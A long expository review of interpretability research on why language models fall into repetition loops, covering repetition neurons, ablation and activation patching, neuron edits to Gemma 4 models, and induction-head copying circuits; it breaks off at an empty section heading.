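# Circuits of attention heads and neurons behind repetitive text in language models

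## Repetitive text, the parts of a language model, and what counts as a circuit

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Sometimes it produces the same words or sentences over and over, often until it reaches the length limit. A repetition loop is a stretch of generated text in which the same token sequence recurs at regular intervals. A cycle is one pass through the sequence, the period is the number of tokens in a cycle, and the onset is the point at which the sequence begins for the second time.

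Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) show a typical case in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They gave a model a passage describing the rim of a crater. The model added a sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence without end.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) found individual neurons that are much more active inside repetitive loops than before them. Switching these neurons off reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. They concluded that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and asked what causes the other 70%. They had also looked at attention heads, the other main component of a language model. They end their list of limitations by asking whether some other specific circuit, beyond neurons and heads taken separately, is at work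 when a model outputs repetitive text. Later research has to answer that question.

### From the text so far to the next token

Given some text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

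Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 shifts the draw towards the more probable ones. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed this method after showing that decoding for maximum likelihood causes repetition. In a test on model-written literary reviews, *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reports loops in 14.5% of cases under greedy decoding and 4.5% when sampling at temperature 1.0. The decoding rule therefore affects how often loops occur, but it only chooses tokens using probabilities the network has already computed. The 4.5% loop rate at temperature 1.0 means that those probabilities sometimes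 heavily favour the loop.

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. In every layer, attention heads and an MLP, or feed-forward network, compute updates from the stream and add them back to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the current token assigns weights to earlier tokens and adds a weighted combination of information from them to the current stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons (Gemma-2B, a small Google model, has 294,912 across its 18 layers). Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

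Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, the stream after the last layer $L$ is therefore a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r}\Delta h_{\ell,r} + \sum_{i} a_{\ell,i}\,w_{\ell,i}\Big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoding of the input token, $\Delta h_{\ell,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in that layer, and $w_{\ell,i}$ is its output vector. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It is convenient because the model computes the logits from $h_L$, so a researcher can estimate how much each head or neuron adds to the logit of the repeated token.

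The sum can mislead, though, because each term depends on what earlier components added to the stream. A head in layer 5 may contribute nothing directly to the logit of the repeated token and still be indispensable, because it activates a neuron in layer 12.

### Components and the connections between them

Researchers talk about circuits because of that dependence. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identified computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a subgraph of the model's full computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. An edge is the effect of one component's output on a later component's input.

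Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a small, made-up example of a circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize". The circuit has two components, an edge from the head to the neuron, and a task that neither component could do alone.

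A researcher who knew only that this head and this neuron both matter could not tell the true circuit from one in which the head raises "Prize" directly and the neuron only boosts or damps the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that intervening on whole components cannot distinguish these two arrangements. To distinguish them, the experimenter must change what one component passes to the other while leaving the first component's other effects unchanged.

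Research on repetition began with lists of this kind. Hiraoka and Inui counted the repetition neurons and induction heads (heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token) in each layer of several models. They found that two peaks in the counts coincide in Gemma-2B, but found no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. They took the comparison to reveal coordinated interactions between heads and neurons, but layer counts can't support that conclusion. The residual stream carries a head's output through every later layer, so a head may be closely linked to a neuron ten layers away and unrelated to one in its own layer. Whether the peaks coincide is therefore not evidence for or against an edge between a head and a neuron in any of the three models.

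### Ablation and activation patching

Claims about which components matter rest mostly on two kinds of experiment. One is ablation, in which the researcher overwrites a component's activation, either with zero or with its average over many texts, and sees what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. A neuron may matter for grammar, topic and copying at once, and both versions of ablation disturb all of these, so a loop may stop because the model stopped copying or because its text became incoherent. Hiraoka and Inui checked for the second possibility by measuring perplexity, a standard score of how badly a model predicts text, and found that zeroing the repetition neurons worsened it only slightly.

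Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the activations from one run, and pastes some of them into the other. For repetition, one prompt might be "I love oranges . I love" and the other "They sell apples . I love". The prompts have the same length and end in the same words, but only the first contains an earlier "I love" followed by "oranges". Pasting a head's output from the first run into the second shows whether that output is enough to make "oranges" more probable. Pasting in the opposite direction shows whether the original prediction depends on that output. The comparison excludes the effects of anything the two prompts share, such as being in English, so the result holds only for the particular difference between them.

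One direction of pasting tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, and the other tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that restoring it brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If a component C responds only when A and B are both active, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still missing. If C responds to either A or B, restoring one of them is enough to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting only one has no visible effect.

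The "or" case occurs in real models: researchers have found backup heads that do little until another head is disabled, then compensate for its loss. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. Backup may also explain why 70% of the repetition remains after the repetition neurons are removed, though the match between the two figures is a coincidence. The remaining repetition may come from other components that were causing it all along, or from components that took over once the neurons were removed. Treating the 30% drop as the neurons' share of the cause assumes the first explanation, but ablating the neurons alone cannot distinguish between the two.

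The tests for a whole circuit are stricter. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted run. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Researchers should therefore not expect a perfect score from a repetition circuit, but anyone who proposes one still has to name its edges and run both tests.

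### The self-reinforcement effect

Any such circuit has to account for a regularity that Xu and colleagues measured in 2022. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to a model, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In the oranges example, they would record how probable "oranges" is after "I love" when the text already contains "I love oranges ." once, twice, or fifty times. They did this with 3,000 sentences, a third from Wikipedia, a third from books, and a third made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

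A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off. This tendency of each repetition to make the next more probable is called the self-reinforcement effect. The probability rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable at the start. This matters for greedy decoding, which produces such sentences. The probability of the random strings also rose, so the copying does not depend on the text making sense.

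Human writing rarely repeats itself this way. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles on which the model was trained, only about 0.02% of sentences immediately repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier, but they measured only output probabilities and did not look for the shortcut inside the model.

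Their model had 750 million parameters, small even then, but larger models still get stuck in loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops in the newer Gemma 4 family. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops and found them in every model, at rates from under 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking to 62% for a small distilled reasoning model. On ordinary benchmarks, the rates in that study were mostly close to zero, so looping now occurs mainly on particular kinds of task.

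Xu and colleagues studied prompted repetition, where they typed in the repetitions themselves, whereas Duan and colleagues counted loops that arose naturally after text that did not yet repeat. A mechanism that explains prompted repetition need not explain how natural loops start.

### Starting, sustaining and leaving a loop

A circuit for repetition could explain how a loop starts, what sustains it, or why the model fails to leave it. One circuit might explain all three, but there is no reason to assume so, and the evidence so far suggests that these roles are partly split among different circuits.

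Loops seem to begin before the text repeats. Duan and colleagues trace many of them to an impasse in which a reasoning model cannot solve the problem but does not stop, and produces attempt after attempt with many words like "But" and "Wait". The sentences still differ in wording, but the model's internal states have already begun to cycle. A simple classifier on those states flagged between 64% and 76% of coming loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, though it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal texts. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports that measures of repeated text, and of the model's confidence in its next token, respond only after the onset, whereas classifiers on internal activations gave the earliest warnings on all three models tested. Neither result identifies a cause, since a classifier can pick up a symptom, but they do mean that a search limited to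 text that already repeats will miss the start of the loop.

Hiraoka and Inui's method has this limitation because it ranks neurons by their average activation in the 30 tokens after the onset minus their average in the 30 tokens before. A neuron that started the loop by firing in a burst just before the onset would get a low score, possibly a negative one. The ranking therefore finds neurons that are more active once a loop is under way, which may help sustain it.

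Lazaridis and colleagues found the same distinction in the smallest Gemma 4 model. When they ablated one layer at a time, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the probability of the next loop token, but edits to layers 10 and 12 best prevented loops over complete generations. They interpret this to mean that the later layers settle the choice of the repeated token, while the earlier ones affect whether the text enters a loop. The result comes from one model, and the ranking of layers varied between looping texts, so it supports treating the two questions separately but does not yet answer either.

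In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculate how likely a loop is to continue after a sequence has occurred $k$ times. If $Q_j$ is the probability of completing one more cycle after $j$ cycles, the probability that the loop survives at least $m$ more is $Q_k \cdot Q_{k+1} \cdots Q_{k+m-1}$. If every factor is 0.99, the loop has about a 37% chance of lasting another hundred cycles, and it eventually ends. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the sampler discards every alternative once the next loop token reaches a probability of 0.9. If this happens at every position in the cycle, the factor is exactly 1 and the model cannot leave the loop. Chen and Wang tested eleven models of up to 9 billion parameters on sequences repeated up to 200 times. Between 71% and 100% of the sequences were locked in this way throughout the last ten repetitions under top-p at 0.9,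 compared with none under pure sampling.

Part of the failure to leave a loop therefore comes from the decoding rule, not from any component of the network. The decoding rule also makes ablations harder to interpret. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers the probability of the loop token from 0.999 to 0.95. The neuron contributes to the loop, but under top-p sampling at 0.9 the output will not change. Greedy decoding, which Hiraoka and Inui used, is even less sensitive, because the loop token only has to remain more probable than any other token. An experiment can detect such a neuron by measuring probabilities, but not by counting the loops that survive ablation.

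## The view that a few neurons drive repetition

The simplest account of repetition is that a small number of neurons cause it. If some neurons activate more strongly with every cycle and their output vectors promote copying, each cycle makes the next more likely. Xu and colleagues measured this self-reinforcement effect. Other behaviours also seem to depend on very few neurons. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi found that a single neuron can mediate refusals in safety-trained models, which inspired the work of Lazaridis and colleagues.

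Hiraoka and Inui suggest, more specifically, that active repetition neurons lead the model to copy the earlier text as if that were its task, much as a few examples of translation in a prompt lead it to translate.

### Neurons that become active inside loops

To find such neurons, Hiraoka and Inui collected repetitive texts that models had generated themselves. They sampled ten tokens to start each text and let the model continue greedily. They kept the text if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, with at least 50 tokens on either side of the point where the repetition began. They gathered 1,000 such texts from each of Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLM-jp-3-1.8B, a Japanese model.

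For each neuron $n$ they computed the mean activation $a_n$ over the 30 tokens before the onset, across all 1,000 texts, and the mean $\bar{a}_n$ over the 30 tokens that begin at the onset. The neuron's score is the difference:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

The experimenter chooses a number $K$, and the $K$ neurons with the highest scores are called repetition neurons. The looping texts from Gemma-2B alone cover topics from baking to students' mental health, so neurons tied to one topic should mostly average out. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) used the same procedure, with the same window and number of texts.

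In all four models, only a few neurons had very high scores. The top four in Gemma-2B also became steadily more active as the repetition went on, as expected if a few neurons drive repetition.

However, the score is in raw activation units, so a neuron whose values are usually large can score highly after a modest relative change, which may explain part of the long tail. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by correlating each neuron's activation with a score for how repetitive the output is. In two models of protein sequences, ESM3 and ProtGPT2, the correlations centre on zero and no neuron stands out. The paper presents this as a sign that repetition involves many dimensions at once. Whether a few neurons stand out may therefore depend on the model and the measure. The result doesn't refute Hiraoka and Inui, because protein sequences aren't prose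 and a neuron can contribute to repetition even if its activation doesn't correlate strongly with it.

Hiraoka and Inui took the top 0.5% of neurons in each model (about 1,475 in Gemma-2B) and found more in the last layer than in any other, with a second, smaller peak in the intermediate layers. They suggest that the intermediate neurons detect the repeating pattern and the last-layer neurons make the model replicate it. They did not test this, and they list the difference between the two groups as an open question. In the larger Gemma-7B, most of the repetition neurons were in the last layer.

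The last-layer neurons can't copy text alone, because some earlier component has to look up the next token. No attention head comes after these neurons, so they act on the logits directly, and each one can only favour the same fixed set of tokens. For example, the neuron that promotes "driveway" in one loop can't promote "basil" in the next. To repeat a particular phrase, the last layer would need different neurons for different tokens, switched on by earlier components that had already identified the next token. Alternatively, its neurons might only strengthen a choice already present in the residual stream.

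### Switching the neurons off and on

Hiraoka and Inui tested the repetition neurons on 100 new looping texts per model. They set the neurons to zero from the first token of the second cycle onwards and let the model continue. In one text, Gemma-2B lists things to love about a home and then keeps repeating "The driveway?". With 600 neurons set to zero, it writes the phrase once and continues with ordinary prose.

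All 100 texts looped initially, so any disturbance could only lower the number that looped. Hiraoka and Inui therefore repeated the experiment with equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. Zeroing the repetition neurons removed more loops than zeroing random ones, so the effect is at least partly specific to them.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, taking 100 texts per model that did not loop and adding 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron from the 51st token on. More texts looped as they activated more neurons, and the repetition neurons again had a stronger effect than random ones.

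This second result is harder to interpret because activating random neurons also produced many loops, which Hiraoka and Inui attribute to unstable internal states. Activating 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B, or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, pushed perplexity above 100, so these models were no longer working normally. Some of the loops may result from general damage to the model, regardless of which neurons were activated.

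In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains when the intervention began. It finished its sentence and then started to copy sentences it had written before the intervention. This suggests a more specific effect than general damage, which would more likely have made the model repeat its latest few words.

Hiraoka and Inui base their estimate of roughly 30% on two maximum reductions, 25% and 35%. The 35% comes from Gemma-2B alone, at the best setting they found after varying the window and the number of texts. Zeroing neurons had a weaker effect in Gemma-7B.

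A larger problem is that the share of texts in which ablation stops the loop doesn't measure how much of the repetition a component causes. If a loop needs both a copying head and a repetition neuron, ablating either one stops it, and the two shares add up to 200%. If either is enough, ablating one at a time never stops the loop, and the shares add up to zero. The "other 70%" is therefore not a share of the cause that other components must account for. The experiment supports only the smaller claim that silencing these neurons from the onset of repetition stops greedy decoding from looping in up to a quarter of looping texts, or a third at the best settings.

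### Repetition neurons in machine translation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, found repetition neurons by a different route. They wanted to repair translations by LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, which sometimes repeated a phrase until the output ended. They scored each neuron by integrated gradients, a method that raises the activation from zero to its actual value $v$ in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds:

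$$\mathrm{Attr} = v\int_0^1 f'(\alpha v)\,d\alpha$$

$f$ is the probability that the model writes the repeated phrase a second time, as a function of this one activation. With everything else fixed, the integral equals $f(v) - f(0)$, the amount the probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. A high score therefore means the neuron affects the output, whereas a high $\Delta_n$ only means it is active at the right time.

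A neuron might score highly because it helps produce that particular phrase, whether or not it is a repeat. To exclude such neurons, Wang and colleagues computed the same score for the phrase's first appearance. They took the top 300 neurons for the repetition, removed any that were also in the top 300 for the first appearance, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons that remained.

Zeroing these five neurons cut repetition by 8.6% in Chinese-to-English translation and left translation quality almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues then ran the search separately for four translation directions, English to and from Chinese and German, and kept only the neurons found in all four. Zeroing these shared neurons cut repetition by 26% in Chinese-to-English and by 19% to 39% across the four directions. Neurons found across different languages are probably related to repetition rather than to particular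 words.

Only 0.18% to 1.46% of the unedited model's translations contained a repetition error, so even the largest improvement amounts to about four sentences in a thousand.

Wang and colleagues concluded that neurons are responsible for repetition and attention heads for recognising the target language, but one of their own results fits this poorly. When they summed the average outputs of 32 heads that matter for translation and added the sum to the residual stream, repetition in Chinese-to-English rose from 0.35% to about 2% of translations. The experiments therefore can't rule out a role for heads in repetition. This result doesn't show that heads normally cause the loops, though, since a large addition to the stream may cause them much as activating random neurons does.

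### Small edits to the Gemma 4 models

In the most ambitious attempt to fix loops through a few neurons, Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the weights of four of Google's Gemma 4 models. A permanent edit acts before repetition begins, so it can affect whether a loop starts, whereas Hiraoka and Inui intervened only once the text had begun to repeat.

Gemma 4 tends to loop when it lists facts, such as the 88 constellations or the episodes of the television series *Firefly*. Lazaridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a tight loop, the model repeats exactly the same 5 to 40 tokens at least three times at the end of its output. In a soft loop, the list goes on but at least four consecutive entries are the same. The smallest model, E2B, got the first 47 constellations mostly right and then gave "Volans" for every number from 48 to 88. The model still counts upwards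 correctly in a soft loop, so a mechanism that copied whatever followed the same text earlier would not fully explain it.

Lazaridis and colleagues searched in three steps. They first recorded a looping output and zeroed the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn, to see which layers affected the probability of the next loop token $t$. In a promising layer, they then scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of $t$ and summing over positions $p$:

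$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

This score, which differs from Hiraoka and Inui's despite the shared symbol, estimates how much the log-probability of the loop token would change if the neuron were set to zero. It is negative for neurons that support the loop and positive for neurons that oppose it. Computing it for every neuron takes only one forward and one backward pass, but the estimate assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to its activation.

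In the last step, they tested edits on complete outputs. They zeroed the output weights of high-ranking neurons, amplified them, or inverted their sign. Inverting the sign made a neuron that had pushed towards the loop push away from it. The 26B model needed a different kind of edit because it is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In this model, they switched off whole experts that it used far more often inside a loop than before it.

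They chose the edits using eight list prompts, with eight random seeds each and with reasoning mode both on and off. They then froze the edits and tested them on new seeds and six other prompts. As a control, they made five random edits per model, applying the same operations to the same number of units in the same layers.

| Model | Edit | Loops on the prompts used to choose the edit (of 128) | Loops on held-out prompts (of 96) | Fewer held-out loops than all five random edits? |
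|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron in layer 10 inverted, 1 in layer 12 amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons in layer 18 zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons in layer 36 zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | Only with reasoning on |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | No |

Across the four models, the number of loops in 384 held-out outputs fell from 46 to 12. The E4B result is the strongest evidence for the neuron account. Zeroing three of the model's 430,080 neurons left two loops, while zeroing three random neurons in the same layer left an average of about 15. General benchmarks showed no detectable loss.

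The other three models support the account less well. In 31B the edit covers 0.08% of the MLP neurons, which is a small fraction but more than a few neurons. The size of the edit also affects the comparison with random edits. With reasoning on, zeroing 1,062 random neurons in the same layer cut the loops from 13 to about 8 on average, so nearly half of the improvement from editing the chosen neurons may not depend on which neurons were chosen. Lazaridis and colleagues picked these prompts because the unedited model loops on them, and almost any change to the model is likely to break some of those loops.

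In 26B the three units are experts, each containing many neurons. The model used these experts for under 6% of tokens before the recorded loop and for over 60% inside it, yet switching them off did no better than switching off random experts. Heavy use inside a loop is thus a poor guide to what keeps the loop going. Hiraoka and Inui's score relies on the same kind of comparison, so the evidence for their causal claim comes from their random-neuron control.

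The held-out test was also narrow. Four of its six prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits, and every loop occurred on those four. The two new prompts, for lists of US states and chemical elements, produced no loops before or after editing. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the reduction over all models was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each individual model included zero.

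Inverting neuron 3513 in layer 10 of E2B removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to choose it, but on held-out prompts it only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs. It fixed five loops and caused three new ones, a change well within chance ($p = 0.727$). The held-out test therefore gives little support to the idea that a single neuron controls the failure. The edit also reduced the number of answers that ended naturally from 90 to 81. A two-neuron version left only one loop, but it also reduced natural endings to 81.

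An output may still fail even if no loop is detected. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the 26B and 31B models write up to 8,000 tokens, the edits mostly replaced verbatim loops with endless self-correction. The edits can stop a model from repeating a wrong episode title, but they don't provide the correct title.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which is outside the Gemma family, the best edit inverted 100 neurons in layer 12. On 400 fresh prompts, it reduced loops from 74 to 42, fixing 56 and introducing 24. Lazaridis and colleagues also trained the same model on pairs of preferred and rejected tokens at the points where loops begin. An early-stopped version of this training removed all 74 loops. The same procedure gave no net improvement on E4B, where editing three neurons had been enough, so neither approach is reliably better. The number of neurons needed seems to depend on the model.

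### Rankings that change from one loop to the next

Lazaridis and colleagues found that neuron rankings differed widely between loops in the same model, which is evidence against a fixed set of neurons driving repetition. They used six recorded loops each from E4B and 31B, and ranked all the neurons in the edited layer separately for each loop. For two loops from the same prompt, the rank correlation averaged 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The top hundred neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. The edited layer did not have the strongest effect in any of the twelve recordings.

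These figures are evidence against a fixed set of neurons, but the overlap is greater than chance would produce. A layer of E4B has about 10,000 neurons, so two random sets of a hundred would share only about one on average. A small core of neurons may recur from loop to loop while most of the others change.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the score used on Gemma 4 measures how much each neuron supports the particular token being repeated. If one loop repeats "Volans" and another repeats "Scorpius", different neurons may support the two names. Wang and colleagues tried to remove such token-specific neurons by comparing the second appearance of a phrase with its first, and Hiraoka and Inui averaged over 1,000 texts. The Gemma 4 score has no such correction, so its rankings probably mix neurons that support repetition in general with neurons that support the repeated token.

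The search for the 31B edit supports the same conclusion. The model often got stuck repeating the title "The Message" on the *Firefly* prompt and "The Detail" on a prompt about another series, *The Wire*. Zeroing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 outputs, compared with 13 without any edit. Zeroing the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* together with the top 100 for *The Wire* left none. Lazaridis and colleagues take this to mean that different neurons sustain different loops in the same layer.

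In the translation experiments, by contrast, the shared neurons worked better than those from a single direction. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the shared sets in 31B contained only 10 to 33 neurons, while the combined set contained over a thousand. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of which neurons were zeroed from the effect of how many. A fair test would zero equal numbers of shared and prompt-specific neurons, using loops about unrelated topics.

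### Where the loop token appears and where an edit works

In E2B, the layers that determine the loop token are far from the layers where edits prevent loops. Lazaridis and colleagues examined a loop in which the model predicted "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", with probability 0.99997. Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 cut that probability to 0.017, zeroing the attention in layer 14 cut it to almost zero, and zeroing the MLP in layer 15 cut it to 0.002. Zeroing any other layer made little difference. Yet editing neurons in layer 15 made the looping worse, because the model switched to another constellation.

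Lazaridis and colleagues found the useful neuron in layer 10 only by trying edits in layers 8 to 20 and counting loops in complete outputs. Zeroing that neuron at the loop position changes the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. They explain that its effect is tiny at any one token but builds up over hundreds of tokens, gradually steering the text towards a repeated answer. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the build-up.

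Inverting a neuron removes its contribution and adds the opposite one, which the original model never had. That addition could prevent loops that the neuron had no part in causing. Zeroing a neuron only removes its contribution. Zeroing the three layer-10 neurons that most supported the loop still left 4 of the original 13 loops, each stuck on a constellation name.

Research on factual knowledge had already found a similar gap between locating and editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact such as the city of the Space Needle, they added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. Separately, they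 edited the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured how well the edit worked.

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work better at the layers where the fact was located. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between the two measurements was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and knowing where the fact was located raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding where an intervention can override it. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the behaviour came from the edited place.

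The result was similar when Hase and colleagues erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. Knowing the fact's location explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. A successful edit of any kind to Gemma 4 is therefore weak evidence about where its loops come from. Inverting and amplifying neurons in E2B gives the weakest evidence, because those edits add an effect that the unedited model never had. Zeroing neurons supports a narrower claim. If loops stop when three neurons are zeroed, but not when three random neurons in the same layer are zeroed, the first three contributed something that those loops needed.

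Even then, the loop may not be computed in the neurons. In the E2B loop, zeroing the attention in layer 14 removed the repeated token as thoroughly as zeroing the MLP in layer 13 or layer 15, so the neurons in those two layers could not sustain the loop without the attention heads in layer 14.

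## The view that copying attention heads drive repetition

Attention may have been essential to the "Scorpius" loop because only attention heads can bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A model about to write the same name for the tenth time could be copying it from the previous nine, and researchers already knew of heads that do this, called induction heads. If induction heads cause repetition, each copied token makes the text more repetitive, which gives the heads more to copy.

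### How two heads copy a sequence

In the text A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, an induction head at the second A should predict B. It has to find B, but B's encoding doesn't show that A came before it, so a head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how a pair of attention heads predicts B after the second A in the sequence A B … A. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at B also encodes that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A uses this information to attend to B and raises B's logit.

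Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, write out weights that make a two-layer transformer do this. They assume that token encodings have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two different encodings is about zero. Let $e_A$ be the encoding of A, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix with which the previous-token head turns an encoding into a "preceded by" mark. After the first layer, the stream at B is

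$$x_B = e_B + \Phi e_A$$

The induction head compares a query from the current position with a key from every position $j$. In simplified form, its score for position $j$ is

$$s_j = x_{\text{now}}^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = \sum_k e_k(\Phi e_k)^\top$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ matches each token with the mark that means "preceded by this token". At the second A, the query contains $e_A$, so the score is about 1 at B, which carries the "preceded by A" mark, and about 0 everywhere else. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_j$. With these four positions, B receives $\exp(1)/(\exp(1)+3)$, or 48% of the attention. A head with larger weights in $W_{QK}$ would give B nearly all of it.

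The head then copies what it has found. If $u_v$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of token $v$, the copying step is

$$\Delta\text{logit}(v) = u_v^\top \sum_j \alpha_j W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = \sum_v u_v e_v^\top$$

$W_{OV}$ maps the encoding of any token to an output that raises that token's logit, so the logit of B rises by about $\alpha_B$. This works for any tokens A and B, so the same two heads can copy a string of random tokens. That fits Xu and colleagues' finding that random strings also became more probable with repetition.

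The previous-token head and the induction head already form a circuit, connected by the signal that the first writes and the second reads. This circuit contains no neurons, so it can be at most part of a circuit that includes both heads and neurons.

The exact analysis also comes from very small models, with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice and look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability. To test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, they studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They rate their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large models with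 MLPs. In a model such as Llama or Gemma, "induction head" usually means a head that does well on a copying test, and the earlier head it relies on may not have been identified.

### From copying to a loop

An idealised induction head already produces something like the self-reinforcement effect. Suppose the text contains $k$ earlier cycles with a period of $P$ tokens, and $N$ other tokens. Each cycle has one position that matches the current token. If a matching position counts $m$ times as much as any other before the softmax divides up the attention, the share that goes to the correct next token is

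$$w_k = \frac{km}{km + k(P-1) + N}$$

With $m = 100$, a period of 10 and 200 other tokens, the share is 32% after one cycle, 67% after five and 84% after twenty. It levels off at 92%.

The head also has to overcome what the model learned in training. Wang and Sato give their transformer an MLP that stores $\pi(B \mid A)$, the probability that B follows A in the training data. With $\beta$ for the strength of the head's output, the logit of B after A becomes

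$$\text{logit}(B) = \beta\,w_k + \log \pi(B \mid A)$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so in this construction the stored knowledge can lower a token's score but never raise it. If B normally follows A once in a thousand times and another token D follows it half the time, the head must add more than $\log 500$, about 6.2, to B's score to make B more likely than D. Xu and colleagues found that sentences with a higher initial probability levelled off at a higher probability, and the formula gives the same result because the head has a smaller gap to close.

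The idealised head explains the gradual rise less well. Xu and colleagues' prompts contained only copies of one sentence, so $N$ was close to 1. With the same values of $m$ and $P$, the share reaches 91% after one copy and can rise by only one more point. The idealised head would therefore produce one large jump, but the measured probability kept rising with almost every copy. This may be because real induction heads, which attend to the first token of the text when they find no match, move away from it only gradually. Several heads may also match longer and longer stretches of text, and later components may respond to how long the repetition has lasted, as the most active repetition neurons in Gemma-2B seem to do.

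Loops can last for thousands of tokens, and the previous-token head has to keep working throughout. Wang and Sato find that whether it can do so depends on how the model represents position. In the simplified training they analyse, the link from position $t$ to the one before it weakens roughly as $1/t$ if the model encodes absolute positions, but is equally strong at every position if the model encodes the distance between tokens.

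### Induction head toxicity

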